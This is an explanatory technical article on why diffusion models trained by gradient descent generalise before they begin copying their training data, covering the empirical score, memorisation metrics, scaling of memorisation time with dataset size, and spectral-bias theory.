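# How Gradient-Based Training Keeps Diffusion Models from Memorising Their Data

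## Why the exact minimiser of the training loss copies the data

A diffusion model is a program that generates new data, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing it little by little. During training, a procedure adds noise to a set of examples and adjusts a neural network until the network predicts the added noise well. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen generate images this way, and other diffusion models produce audio, video and molecular structures.

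Training reduces a quantity called the training loss, whose exact minimum has a known formula. A model at that minimum would generate nothing except its training examples. Such near-copying, called memorisation, can expose private or copyrighted data. It also defeats the purpose of the model, which is to generalise, meaning to generate new samples that are faithful to the distribution behind the examples. Ordinary training runs do not end at the minimum. For example, in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) trained a standard model on all 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and found no copies among 10,000 samples.

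### From data to noise and back

Let x be a training example, written as a list of d numbers (for an image, its pixel values). Noising replaces x by

y = μx + σξ

where ξ is a list of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution, σ is the noise level, and μ is a factor that shrinks the data. In one common scheme μ falls towards 0 while σ rises towards 1, so that every example ends as almost pure noise. Another scheme keeps μ at 1 and lets σ grow large.

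At each noise level σ, the noised data have a probability density p_σ(y). The score is the gradient of the log-density, ∇ log p_σ(y). At each point y, it gives the direction in which the log-density rises fastest and how steeply it rises. The population score is calculated from the true data distribution after noising, and the empirical score from the noised training set.

Generation reverses the noising. A sampler draws a point of pure noise and moves it in small steps while σ falls, using the score to choose each step. Some samplers add fresh randomness at every step and some do not. For data without shrinking, the version without randomness follows the equation

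dy/dσ = −σ · score(y, σ)

from a large σ down to 0. With the population score in this equation, the endpoints follow the true data distribution. Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, point out that practitioners can control the other errors in this process, such as the finite step size and the imperfect starting noise. The quality of the score is the one thing left uncontrolled.

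### The loss and its exact minimiser

Nobody can compute the population score directly, because the data density is unknown. Denoising score matching gets round this with an identity from the 1950s: the average clean x behind a noisy y equals (y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y))/μ. A function that denoises as well as possible, in the sense of least squares, therefore determines the score. With n training examples x₁, …, xₙ, the loss of a candidate score s at noise level σ is

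L(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ E ‖ s(μxᵢ + σξ, σ) + ξ/σ ‖²

where E averages over the noise ξ. Training usually multiplies this by σ², so that the network predicts the noise itself (up to a sign), and averages over many noise levels.

To find the minimiser, fix a noisy point y. Any of the n examples could have produced it, and each one implies a different target for s(y), namely (μxᵢ − y)/σ². Under squared error the best single answer to several targets is their average, weighted by the probability that each is the right one. All examples are equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives

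s_emp(y, σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ(y) (μxᵢ − y)/σ²

wᵢ(y) = exp(−‖y − μxᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − μxⱼ‖²/2σ²)

This is the empirical score. Each term pulls y towards one training example, and nearby examples have more weight. The formula contains no information about what lies between the examples.

At high noise the weights are nearly equal, and the sample is pulled towards the average of the data. At low noise one example has nearly all the weight. Suppose the squared distances from y to two examples are 4 and 5. The farther example has about 61 per cent of the nearer one's weight at σ = 1, but only e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²², of it at σ = 0.1. Once one example xᵢ dominates, the sampling equation is very close to dy/dσ = (y − xᵢ)/σ. Its solution approaches xᵢ at a distance proportional to σ, so the sample equals the training example when the noise reaches zero. *An exact information theory of generalization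 phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) likewise describes an optimal process that estimates which training image the noisy one came from and flows back to it.

Baptista and colleagues proved that, without added randomness, every path of the sampler ends either at a training point or on a boundary where two or more training points are equally near. They conjecture, with numerical support, that a path started from random noise has probability zero of ending on such a boundary. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that the empirical score reproduces the training set unless the data set size n grows exponentially with the dimension d.

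### Two training points on a line

A small example shows how strange the empirical score looks at low noise. Put two training points at −1 and +1, leave the data unshrunk (μ = 1) and set σ = 0.1. The weight on +1 is 1/(1 + exp(−2y/σ²)), and the weighted average of the two points, which is the best denoised guess, simplifies to tanh(y/σ²). The empirical score is therefore

(tanh(y/σ²) − y)/σ²

Suppose the two points came from a uniform distribution on [−1, 1]. The population score is then almost zero except near the ends of the interval.

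| y | Denoised guess, empirical | Empirical score | Population score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 75.2 | about 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.995 | 96.5 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 50.0 | about 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | −8.0 |

If the data are uniform, a noisy value of 0.03 almost certainly came from somewhere close to 0.03, so the correct denoiser leaves it nearly unchanged. The empirical denoiser moves it to 0.995. The empirical score rises from −96.5 at y = −0.03 to 96.5 at y = 0.03. Its slope at 0 is (1/σ²)(1/σ² − 1) = 100 × 99 = 9,900, while the population score is nearly flat there. The slope grows roughly as 1/σ⁴, so halving the noise level from 0.1 to 0.05 raises it to 159,600.

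A sampler that follows the empirical score moves every starting point above 0 to +1 and every starting point below 0 to −1, while a start at exactly 0 stays there. Half the samples are therefore +1 and half are −1, with none in between. A smoother function that did not reproduce the score's steep rise would leave samples spread between the two points, which is correct for uniform data. Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a Big Step*, prove that for one-dimensional data in general, the empirical score becomes highly irregular at small σ, as measured by how much its derivative varies.

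### How training lowers the loss

In practice, people generate images with a neural network, not with the formula for the empirical score. The network has p adjustable numbers, called parameters, and gradient descent changes them to lower the loss. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and moves them a short way in the opposite direction: new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient, where the learning rate η sets the length of the move. Training time τ is the number of steps.

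The gradient over all n examples takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it at each step from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is correct on average but varies between batches. Diffusion training also draws fresh noise ξ each time it uses an example. Wu and colleagues stress that SGD is therefore optimising the loss above, which averages over all possible noise and whose minimiser copies the data.

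Explicit regularisation discourages some solutions directly, for instance by adding a term to the loss that penalises large parameters. Implicit regularisation is a preference for some solutions that comes from the training procedure itself. The textbook example is linear regression with more parameters than examples. Infinitely many parameter settings fit the data perfectly and so have the same loss, but gradient descent started from zero converges to the one with the smallest norm.

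### Why overfitting is not harmless here

In supervised learning, where a model predicts labels from inputs, this kind of preference can make a perfect fit harmless, which is called benign overfitting. As p grows, the error on new data often falls, rises to a peak around the size at which the model can only just fit every training label, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. In *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) explain that when a wide network's training behaves like kernel regression, the fitted function splits into a smooth part that captures the signal and narrow spikes at the training inputs that absorb the random errors in the labels. The spikes rarely affect predictions on new data because new inputs almost never land on them.

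In other regressions, an exact fit can consist of the signal plus some harmless errors. Denoising score matching is also a regression, but averaging over the noise removes nearly all random error from its target, leaving the empirical score. A model that fits this target exactly therefore copies the training data.

*Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) shows how score matching differs from ordinary regression in a linear model. When there are fewer examples (n) than dimensions (d), ordinary regression has a d(d − n)-dimensional family of perfect fits, and the training procedure can pick a good one. Score matching at a fixed noise level has exactly one minimiser, because the added noise covers every direction in the space, including those in which the data do not vary. Implicit regularisation can therefore act only before training reaches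 that minimiser.

Their main result is more general and holds for any network. They express both losses as squared distances: the training loss is the distance from the model's score to the empirical score, and the population loss is the distance to the population score. (Each differs from the corresponding denoising loss by a constant that no model can change.) A lemma gives the idea. If one function is close to two others, those two must be close to each other. In squared distances,

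‖s_emp − s_pop‖² ≤ 2‖s_emp − s‖² + 2‖s − s_pop‖²

Averaged over the noise and the random draw of the training set, the sum of the two losses is at least half the mean squared gap between the empirical and population scores. If the data distribution has a reasonably smooth density, that gap goes to infinity as σ goes to 0, so no function can keep both losses small at low noise.

The proof of the lemma treats a noised training point as a typical noised point from the population, which is legitimate only if s does not depend on the training set. A trained network does depend on it, and the main theorem takes another route. A small training loss forces the distribution that the model generates to lie close to the noised training set; a small population loss forces it to lie close to the noised population. If both hold, the noised training set and the noised population must largely overlap. But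 at low noise the noised training set occupies only small balls around n points, each with a radius of order σ√d. A fresh example falls into those balls with appreciable probability only if n is large enough for them to cover much of the data. The result is

n ≥ (8√d · σ)^(−d′/2)

Here σ is the noise level down to which both fits are good, and d′ is the intrinsic dimension of the data. d′ is defined by how quickly the probability that two random examples lie within distance r of each other falls as r shrinks. For data spread regularly over a smooth surface, d′ is the dimension of the surface, which may be far smaller than the number of pixels. The required n grows exponentially with d′. If training weights every noise level down to zero equally, no n is large enough.

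For CIFAR-10 images d is 3,072, and the bracket drops below 1 only when σ is under about 0.0023. At higher noise the inequality does not constrain n. At σ = 0.001 it requires about 3,400 examples if d′ is 20 and about 5 × 10¹⁷ if d′ is 100. So the theorem settles the question in the limit of low noise, but for realistic settings much of the evidence has to come from experiments. In one experiment, Farghly and colleagues trained U-Nets, the usual image-denoising networks, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for a million steps and varied only the width. Narrow networks produced poor images, intermediate ones generalised, and the widest moved towards exact copying. As width increased, the error on 10,000 held-out images fell and then rose, with no second descent.

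*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) did find a second descent when training reused a fixed set of m noise draws for each image instead of drawing fresh noise at every visit. With m = 1 the problem is ordinary regression, and in the paper's simplified model overfitting is benign. With larger m the test loss still peaks and falls again as the model grows, but it settles above its first minimum, and this is already visible at m = 2. The paper calls this overfitting "malign" because gradient descent's bias towards good solutions still operates fully in these models but leads to the empirical score. Real training runs use m in the thousands, so the peak occurs only in very large models. The two papers reach different conclusions about whether double descent exists, but both conclude that a diffusion model cannot fit its training loss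 exactly and still generalise at realistic sample sizes.

### Measuring copying and quality

A model can overfit the training loss without copying the data. In the kernel model of Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues, the training loss can vanish without the generated samples reproducing training examples, although by then the learned score estimates the population score poorly. Studies of memorisation therefore use several measures, which can give conflicting results for the same model.

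Of the signs of memorisation, the gap between training loss and test loss takes the least compute to measure. Bonnaire and colleagues, for example, compare the loss on the training images with the loss on 2,048 held-out images at one low noise level. A gap means that the learned score depends on the particular examples in the training set, but the model may not be copying them yet. In their runs, the gap consistently opened some time before copies appeared. Conversely, samples can drift towards the training set while the held-out loss is still improving, as in work by Garnier-Brun and colleagues cited in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026).

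For copying itself the usual test looks at generated samples. It finds the nearest and second-nearest training images to a sample and counts the sample as a copy if

distance to nearest / distance to second-nearest < 1/3

The memorised fraction is the share of samples that pass. Gu and colleagues took the rule from Yoon and colleagues, who chose 1/3 because it matched human judgements of what counts as a copy. Using a ratio helps avoid flagging plain images, which lie close to many others without copying any of them. But if the training set contains the same picture twice, a perfect copy is equally far from both, the ratio is near 1, and the test misses it. The test can also miss a copy shifted by a few pixels, because it measures distance between pixel values. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) points out that nearest-neighbour tests in general need a meaningful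 distance, which is hard to define for high-dimensional data.

The measured onset of copying also depends on what fraction of samples must be copies. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a threshold of one third and reports the same trends at one sixth and one twelfth. This supports comparisons within one study, but gives less support for comparing onset times between studies.

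Tests that only compare how close samples lie to training images and to held-out images are less reliable. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) applied several tests to 24 generators that reproduced essentially nothing. For seven of them, the share of samples whose nearest real image was in the training set was significantly high, but a count of near-duplicates flagged none. The samples from those seven were closer to the training data, which is a sign of overfitting, but they were not copies. Averaging over a whole model can also hide copies, as *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) shows with a constructed generator. Blatant copies make up 40 per cent of its output, yet an established test detects nothing because the remaining samples fit the data so badly that they offset the copies in the average.

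Feature similarity replaces pixel distance with a comparison between lists of numbers that another neural network produces to describe each image's content. It can recognise a copy that has shifted or changed colour. But two different photographs of the same kind of object also score as similar, so the result depends heavily on the comparison group. When Majhi and Bagchi ranked each image's similarity to its own generations against that of random images, they got 596 false alarms among 2,365 control images, a problem they call semantic leakage. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) found that a calibrated pixel distance identified copies reliably, though it needed some tuning, while two other published detectors responded more to lost variety and image fidelity than to memorisation.

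Most studies measure image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of features that an image-recognition network extracts from generated and real images. A lower FID is better. FID can fall, rise and fall again during training, and it does not measure whether the images are new, since a model that copied its training set perfectly would reproduce the set's statistics. Gu and colleagues found that FID was close to its best in models that copied heavily. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) reports a correlation above 0.95 between FID and the distance of samples from the training data in a generative-modelling competition with 500 legitimate entries, so models with better FID tended to produce samples closer to their training images.

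## Good samples come long before copies

A diffusion model that generalises has not reached the exact minimum of its training loss. One common explanation is that it has too few parameters to reach it. Another, the training-time view, is that even an overparameterised network (one with enough parameters to represent the empirical score of its n examples) generalises first and copies only if training continues for much longer.

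Proponents of this view distinguish the generation time τ_gen, the training step at which samples become good, from the memorisation time τ_mem, the step at which the model begins to copy its training data or at which test loss begins the rise that precedes copying. They claim that τ_gen hardly depends on the training set size n, while τ_mem grows in proportion to n. The model produces good new samples between these two times, and a larger training set makes this window longer.

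Two groups reached this conclusion independently in 2025. Bonnaire and colleagues trained small networks on photographs of faces, while Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained larger ones on several kinds of images and on text.

### Faces: the two times and the window between them

Bonnaire and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, which they reduced to 32 × 32 pixel greyscale images. Their main network was a U-Net with 4 million parameters. They trained it on sets of 128 to 32,768 images, using SGD with momentum (each step also carries over part of the previous steps), a fixed learning rate of 0.01 and batches of up to 512 images. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 images, computed the FID against held-out photographs and counted copies with the distance-ratio test.

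The FID fell quickly to its minimum after about 100,000 steps, whatever the training set size n. It then stayed flat, with no copies among the samples, until the memorised fraction began to rise. That rise started much later for larger n. When the researchers divided each memorised-fraction curve by its final value and plotted it against τ/n, the curves for different training sets coincided and rose at around τ/n = 300. Other thresholds for the copy test gave the same scaling.

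The run with 1,024 images shows both phases. After 190,000 steps none of the 10,000 samples was a copy, and the FID was 35.1. After 1.62 million steps 47.2 per cent were copies. The network and the training images were the same at both points, so a shortage of parameters cannot explain why the earlier samples were new. (Zero copies among 10,000 samples is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03 per cent.)

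For this network and these settings, the two measurements give a rough formula for the window:

τ_gen ≈ 100,000 and τ_mem ≈ 300 n

| n | τ_mem in steps (300 n) | τ_mem / τ_gen |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 38,400 | 0.4 |
| 330 | 99,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,024 | 307,200 | 3.1 |
| 8,192 | 2.5 million | 25 |
| 32,768 | 9.8 million | 98 |

At n = 1,024 the window runs from about 100,000 to 307,000 steps. The two times are equal near n = 330. With fewer images, the network begins to copy before its samples are good, so there is no suitable moment to stop. The formula is least tested at the largest n. The run with 32,768 images lasted 11 million steps, only slightly beyond the predicted onset of copying, and its training and test losses were still close together at the end.

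Both τ_gen and τ_mem were shorter in wider networks. Bonnaire and colleagues varied the base width W, the number of channels in the network's first layers, from 16 to 64, raising the parameter count from 1 million to 16 million. τ_gen was about 3 million divided by W, and τ_mem was proportional to n/W. Doubling the width from 32 to 64 at n = 1,024 would bring τ_gen down to about 47,000 steps and τ_mem to about 154,000. Because both times shrink by the same factor, the training-set size at which the window closes stays roughly the same. Three widths are too few to establish a general rule, and the researchers leave a full account of how the two times depend on the parameter count p to later work.

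A second experiment used data from a known distribution, an equal mixture of two Gaussian clusters in eight dimensions. This let the researchers estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the generated distribution is from the true one. The divergence fell nearly to zero on a timescale that did not depend on n, then rose again at a time proportional to n, as copies appeared.

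### Larger networks, captioned images and text

Favero and colleagues trained U-Nets with about 500 million parameters on CIFAR-10 subsets of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 images, running each for 262,144 steps. They placed τ_mem at the point where the loss on held-out images diverges from the training loss. At each checkpoint, they tested 32,768 generated images for copies, using the same distance ratio as Bonnaire and colleagues.

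Both losses fell together at first and then diverged, after which the share of copies grew steadily. By the end of training, that share ranged from 1 per cent for the largest subset to 100 per cent for the smaller ones. To measure the onset of memorisation more exactly, the researchers recorded the first step, τ_mem, at which the gap between the losses exceeded a fixed threshold. They fitted a power law, τ_mem ∝ n^β, for each of several thresholds, and β was close to 1 each time.

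The model trained on 16,384 images had an FID of 5.4 and no copies when stopped at τ_mem. Its FID was lowest around that point and rose afterwards, as the samples lost variety. The 5.4 cannot be compared with the 35.1 from the CelebA run, because the images, the networks and the reference sets all differ. It does show that a heavily overparameterised network can produce good new images before it copies. (In a further experiment, two models trained on separate halves of a set of faces produced nearly identical images until τ_mem.)

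Favero and colleagues also tested a system closer to practical use. They took Stable Diffusion v2.1, a text-to-image model already trained on the large LAION-2B collection, and continued its training on up to 8,192 captioned images from a smaller LAION set. The training and validation losses again separated at a time proportional to n. They checked for copying by comparing image features from a network built for copy detection. After 8,192 steps, generated images were about as similar to their nearest training images as the closest images in the LAION set are to one another. After 262,144 steps, the similarity had doubled, and some samples were recognisable replicas. This comparison covers only 200 generated images at two checkpoints. It also provides little evidence about τ_gen, since the model could already make good images before the extra training.

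The text experiment used masked diffusion, which hides characters instead of adding Gaussian noise and trains the network to fill them in. The model, MD4, had about 165 million parameters and was trained on sets of 64 to 1,024 passages of 256 characters from text8, a Wikipedia benchmark. Favero and colleagues measured copying as the share of characters in a generated passage that match the closest training passage. Again, τ_mem grew linearly with n. Late in training, one generated passage about French anarchism reproduced a training passage except for a few wrong letters.

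The text result extends the law for τ_mem to a different kind of noise and network, but it is weaker evidence that good samples come first. Before τ_mem the model assigned increasing probability to unseen text, but the researchers do not report whether the passages it wrote were good, and 1,024 short passages give a model little to learn English from.

### Replications, including one with exact rules

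Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, repeated the CIFAR-10 test with their own U-Nets on 2,048 to 16,384 images. Once they rescaled training time by n, the curves for different training sets coincided up to the onset of memorisation. With more data, copies also accumulated more slowly after the onset. Among networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters, the larger ones began to memorise sooner, as the wider ones had on CelebA. Marion and Wu had difficulty finding a setting that gave reasonable images and also reached memorisation within a feasible training run, since small training sets led to copying but poor images, while large ones gave good images but were not memorised in that time.

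Urfin, Bonnaire and two colleagues, all from the first group, obtained the same pattern without running gradient descent on a network (*First Learn, Then Memorize*, 2026). They used a known formula for what an infinitely wide convolutional network would learn from CelebA images, and kept only the r largest components of the solution. A smaller r corresponds roughly to stopping training earlier. With training sets of 256 to 3,072 images, the r needed for good samples was nearly the same for every training-set size n, while the r at which copying began grew in proportion to n. For the smallest sets, copies appeared before the FID reached its minimum, which fits the earlier finding that the window between good samples and copies closes at small n.

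All these image studies use FID or a similar measure to judge when samples are good. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, avoided the need for such a measure by using data that follow exact rules. Each example was a grid of 36 black or white pixels, divided into groups of G pixels, and every group had to contain an even number of black ones. A program can check whether a generated grid obeys the rule and whether it exactly matches a training example. The researchers defined τ_rule, their counterpart of τ_gen, as the first step at which more than 90 per cent of samples obeyed the rule, and τ_mem as the first step at which more than 10 per cent were exact copies.

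Their main model was a diffusion transformer (a diffusion model built on the type of network used in language models) with about 16.5 million parameters. τ_rule depended mainly on the difficulty of the rule: about 1,000 steps for G = 2, 10,000 for G = 3 and 100,000 for G = 4. For the two easiest rules it was the same at every training-set size from 1,024 to 65,536, and for G = 4 and G = 6 it rose slightly with n. τ_mem hardly depended on the rule. Across 34 runs it followed

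τ_mem ≈ 35 n^1.14

For n = 4,096 this gives about 460,000 steps. The window is very wide for G = 2 and much narrower for G = 4. For G = 6 there was no window at n = 1,024 and 2,048, because the models began to copy before they had learned the rule. With 4,096 or more examples they learned the rule first. No model learned the rules with G of 9 or more within a million steps, even though a network with enough training did reproduce valid training examples. So the minimum n for a useful window depends on how hard the data are to learn, and the figure of 330 from CelebA does not apply in general.

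Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-style models, which generate the pixels one at a time, on the same data. For the easier rules, these models also produced good samples before copies, with τ_mem ≈ 2.1 n^0.97, so the pattern is not specific to diffusion. But they copied far sooner: at n = 4,096 the fit gives about 6,700 steps, compared with 460,000 for the diffusion transformer. The researchers suggest that the fresh noise in diffusion training acts as extra data and slows memorisation, whereas GPT-style models are trained on the same opening pixels repeatedly.

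Pooling all rules gives fitted exponents of 1.14, 0.97 and 1.06 for the three models with enough runs. Fits to single rules range from 0.81 to 1.27, but the highest value comes from only two points. The diffusion transformer's eight single-rule exponents all lie between 1.05 and 1.25, which suggests that its τ_mem may grow slightly faster than n.

### What a linear law shows

The studies find that τ_mem grows nearly in proportion to n for U-Nets and transformers, for images and text, and for several definitions of the onset. This is good evidence that the delay is real and that n controls it. The exact exponent is less certain, because most of the experiments span a factor of 8 to 64 in n, and many test the law by checking whether curves coincide after rescaling. Over a factor of 8, an exponent of 1.1 instead of 1 changes τ_mem by only 23 per cent, which is hard to see in such a plot.

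A linear law also does not fix the constant of proportionality, which varies enormously. The table compares the number of steps per training example when memorisation begins, and the equivalent number of passes through the training set (total steps times batch size, divided by n).

| Experiment | Source | Sign of onset | Steps per example | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, U-Net | Bonnaire and colleagues | copies appear | about 300 | about 154,000 |
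| CIFAR-10, U-Net | Favero and colleagues | losses separate | under 16 | under 2,048 |
| LAION, Stable Diffusion | Favero and colleagues | early-stopping checkpoint | about 1 | about 16 |
| Pixel rules, diffusion transformer (n = 4,096) | Wang and colleagues | 10% copies | about 112 | about 29,000 |
| Pixel rules, GPT-style model (n = 4,096) | Wang and colleagues | 10% copies | about 1.6 | about 420 |

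The CIFAR-10 figure is an upper bound because the model with 16,384 images had passed τ_mem before its run ended at 262,144 steps, or 16 steps per image. The rows differ in optimiser, learning rate, network and definition of the onset, so the differences between their figures can't be attributed to any one cause. A constant from one system also can't be used for another, since someone who applied the CelebA figure to the fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion would stop about 300 times too late.

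The column of passes also shows what kind of protection more data can give. At a fixed batch size, a τ_mem proportional to n means a constant number of passes. If a developer adds data and keeps the number of steps the same, the model moves further from copying. If the developer also lengthens the run so that each example is still seen equally often, the extra data bring no additional delay. (Repetition alone does not explain the law, however: Bonnaire and colleagues found that τ_mem still grew with n when every step used the whole training set.)

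Marion and Wu argue that the linear law largely explains why large diffusion models do not memorise, because training stops early and copying would take longer than any reasonable training budget allows. The CelebA numbers make this plausible. If the law still held at a million images, the 4-million-parameter network would need 300 million steps before it copied. Bonnaire and colleagues report that a typical run of 2 million steps takes about 50 hours on two data-centre GPUs, so 300 million would take more than ten months.

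The argument is probably right about the typical training example when a model passes through a large dataset only a few times. It relies on extrapolation, though, since no experiment here measures the onset of copying in datasets larger than tens of thousands of examples. It also concerns averages, and large image models, including Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, do reproduce some of their training images. A τ_mem measured over all samples does not show which examples a model will copy first. The fine-tuning result limits the argument too, because 16 passes through a few thousand images is a practical amount of training.

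### Using the law to stop in time

The simplest way to stop early is to hold some data back and end training when the held-out loss at low noise diverges from the training loss. On CelebA, the two losses diverged before the first copies appeared. The method needs no scaling law, but it requires regular checks and enough data to leave some out of training.

The law also lets developers plan a run in advance. They can train the same kind of model on several small subsets, measure τ_mem on each, fit a power law and extrapolate to the full set. Favero and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by fitting the law to training sets of at most 2,048 images and predicting τ_mem for 16,384. The prediction was within 12 per cent of the measured value.

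Such a prediction holds only if the network and the training settings stay the same, since both affect the constant. Fitting the exponent is also safer than assuming it equals 1. If the true exponent is 1.14 and the developer extrapolates linearly over a factor of 8 in n, the predicted τ_mem is about 25 per cent too low, and training ends early, which at worst reduces quality somewhat. If the true exponent is 0.81, the lowest in the fits by Wang and colleagues, the prediction is almost 50 per cent too high, and the model could already be copying when training ends.

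The best stopping point within the window is not always obvious. On CelebA the FID was roughly flat from τ_gen onwards, while on CIFAR-10 Favero and colleagues found the best value close to τ_mem. In Marion and Wu's own CIFAR-10 runs, the FID fell, rose and fell again, measured against either training or test images. They point out a similar bump in the CelebA curve for n = 1,024. They have no explanation for the bump, and it did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger image collection. A developer who stops training at the bump gets poor images even though the model is not copying.

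Stopping training before τ_mem prevents most copying, but it does not guarantee that the samples are faithful to the true distribution or independent of the training set. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, on CelebA, samples drift towards the training images before that point.

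## Why copying takes longer with more training data

Because τ_mem is roughly proportional to n in such different models, the cause is probably something they share. The main explanation is spectral bias, the tendency of gradient descent to learn the smooth, large-scale components of a function before the fine, local ones. At low noise, the empirical score differs from the population score mainly by sharp features around individual training points. Gradient descent learns these features slowly, and learns each one more slowly when there are more training points.

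### How fast gradient descent learns each component

Suppose a training step corrects a network's error at one noisy input y. The step changes the parameters θ, and this also changes the output s at every other input x. For a small step and a single output, the change at x is proportional to the error at y multiplied by

K(x, y) = ∇θ s(x) · ∇θ s(y)

This function is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is large when a correction at y also changes the output at x strongly.

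K normally changes as the parameters move. In a very wide network with suitable starting weights, however, the parameters barely move during training and K stays almost constant, a situation that theorists call the lazy regime. If the steps are also very small, training becomes a continuous process called gradient flow, for which it is convenient to measure τ as the number of steps times the learning rate. The error e, meaning the target minus the output, then follows a linear equation:

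de/dτ = −T e

Here (T e)(x) is the average of K(x, y) e(y) over the noised training data. The operator T has eigenmodes, which are patterns that it multiplies by a constant λ without changing their shape. Any error is a sum of such modes, and each one shrinks independently of the others:

remaining error in a mode = initial error × exp(−λτ)

The network takes a time of about 1/λ to learn a mode. By τ = 5, it has removed 99.3 per cent of the error in a mode with λ = 1, but only 4.9 per cent in a mode with λ = 0.01.

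Broad patterns have large eigenvalues because, when the error points the same way across a wide region, noised copies of many training examples contribute to correcting it. When the error is confined to the area around one training point, only noised copies of that point contribute.

### The part of the score that differs between training sets

Favero and colleagues split the empirical score into the population score and a residual, and consider noise levels σ much smaller than the distances between training points. Close to a training point xᵢ, the empirical score is then almost exactly −(x − xᵢ)/σ², a field of vectors that point towards xᵢ and have length 1/σ at a distance σ from it. The population score hardly changes over such a short distance, so the residual near xᵢ is this inward-pointing field plus a nearly constant background. A network that copies has learned one such field for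 every training point.

The training loss is an average over n examples, so the noised copies of xᵢ supply 1/n of it. If n doubles, each example's share of the gradient halves, and gradient descent takes twice as long to build the field around that example. All the examples together contribute to the gradient for the broad structure of the data, so that gradient stays about the same size as n grows. This is why τ_mem grows with n while τ_gen does not.

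The same reasoning explains why Bonnaire and colleagues still found the delay when every step used the whole training set. The network then processed every example once per step, whatever n was, but each example had less weight when the training set was larger.

### Linear models learn coarse structure first

The mechanism is easiest to calculate for a linear denoiser, D(x) = Wx + b, with its own W and b at each noise level. In *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, Wang and Pehlevan (2025) solved exactly for its training dynamics under gradient flow. These dynamics depend only on the mean and covariance of the data. Each principal direction of the covariance has a variance λₖ. In photographs of faces, the high-variance directions describe overall shape and the low-variance ones fine texture.

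For data with mean zero, the error of W in direction k decays as exp(−2τ(σ² + λₖ)). High-variance directions converge first, and all directions with variances far below σ² converge at about the same slow rate. Wang and Pehlevan then followed the sampler to see what a partly trained model would generate. The training time needed for the generated variance in a direction to approach its correct value is roughly proportional to 1/λₖ, so a direction with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long. They suggest this could explain why diffusion models often get small details wrong, such as finger joints or the strokes of letters.

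A linear model can also overfit. If n is smaller than d, the training examples do not vary in d − n directions, although the true distribution does. These directions form the null space of the training covariance. After full training, the model pulls samples towards zero in these directions as strongly as if the data had no variance there. Merger and Goldt (2025), in *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models*, concluded that the null space drives overfitting in linear models, and Farghly and colleagues recovered the same result in a two-layer linear network.

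Farghly and colleagues calculated how this error develops. Take data with variance 1 in every direction, noised in a way that keeps the total variance at 1. The correct score is then −y, a line with slope −1. In a null direction, the learned slope at time τ is

slope = −(1 − exp(−2σ⁴τ))/σ²

For σ = 0.1 and a dimension d far larger than n, the formula gives these values:

| Training time τ | Learned slope (correct: −1) | Squared error per dimension |
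|---|---|---|
| 50, or 1/(2σ²) | −0.995 | 0.00002 |
| 500, or 5/σ² | −9.5 | 73 |
| 5,000, or 1/(2σ⁴) | −63 | 3,870 |
| unlimited | −100 | 9,801 |

As σ goes to 0, the error stays bounded if training stops at a time of order 1/σ², but grows as 1/σ⁴ if training runs to the end. The constant in the stopping time still matters, because training for 500 units of time instead of 50 raises the error from almost nothing to 73.

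These linear results explain why overfitting comes late, but not why it comes later with more data. The rate 2σ⁴ does not depend on n. A larger training set only reduces the number of null directions, and once n exceeds d there are usually none left. A linear model also can't copy its training data, since its samples always follow a Gaussian distribution. Explaining the dependence on n requires a nonlinear model that can fit individual training points.

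### Random features: two groups of eigenvalues

Bonnaire and colleagues analysed one of the simplest models that can do this, a two-layer network in which only the second layer learns:

s(x) = A φ(Wx/√d)/√p

The first-layer weights W are random and never change, φ is a nonlinear function such as tanh, and training adjusts the matrix A. The model's size is represented by p, the number of random features (hidden units). The data come from a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution. The calculation assumes that d, n and p are very large, with fixed ratios between them.

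Since the output is linear in A, gradient flow has an exact solution. Its speeds depend on the eigenvalues of a p × p matrix that records how strongly each pair of features is correlated over the noised training data. Bonnaire and colleagues calculated the distribution of these eigenvalues using methods from random matrix theory and statistical physics. When p is much larger than n and n is much larger than d, there are three kinds:

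| Number of eigenvalues | Typical size | What training gains from them |
|---|---|---|
| d | p/d | the population score |
| n | p/n | the fit to individual training examples |
| p − n − d | a constant | nothing: neither loss changes |

At a fixed noise level, the learning time of a mode is proportional to (p/d) divided by its eigenvalue. This gives a time of order 1 for the first row, which is τ_gen, and of order n/d for the second, which is τ_mem. The model size p cancels from the ratio τ_mem/τ_gen, which fits the CelebA experiments, where the ratio hardly changed with the width of the network.

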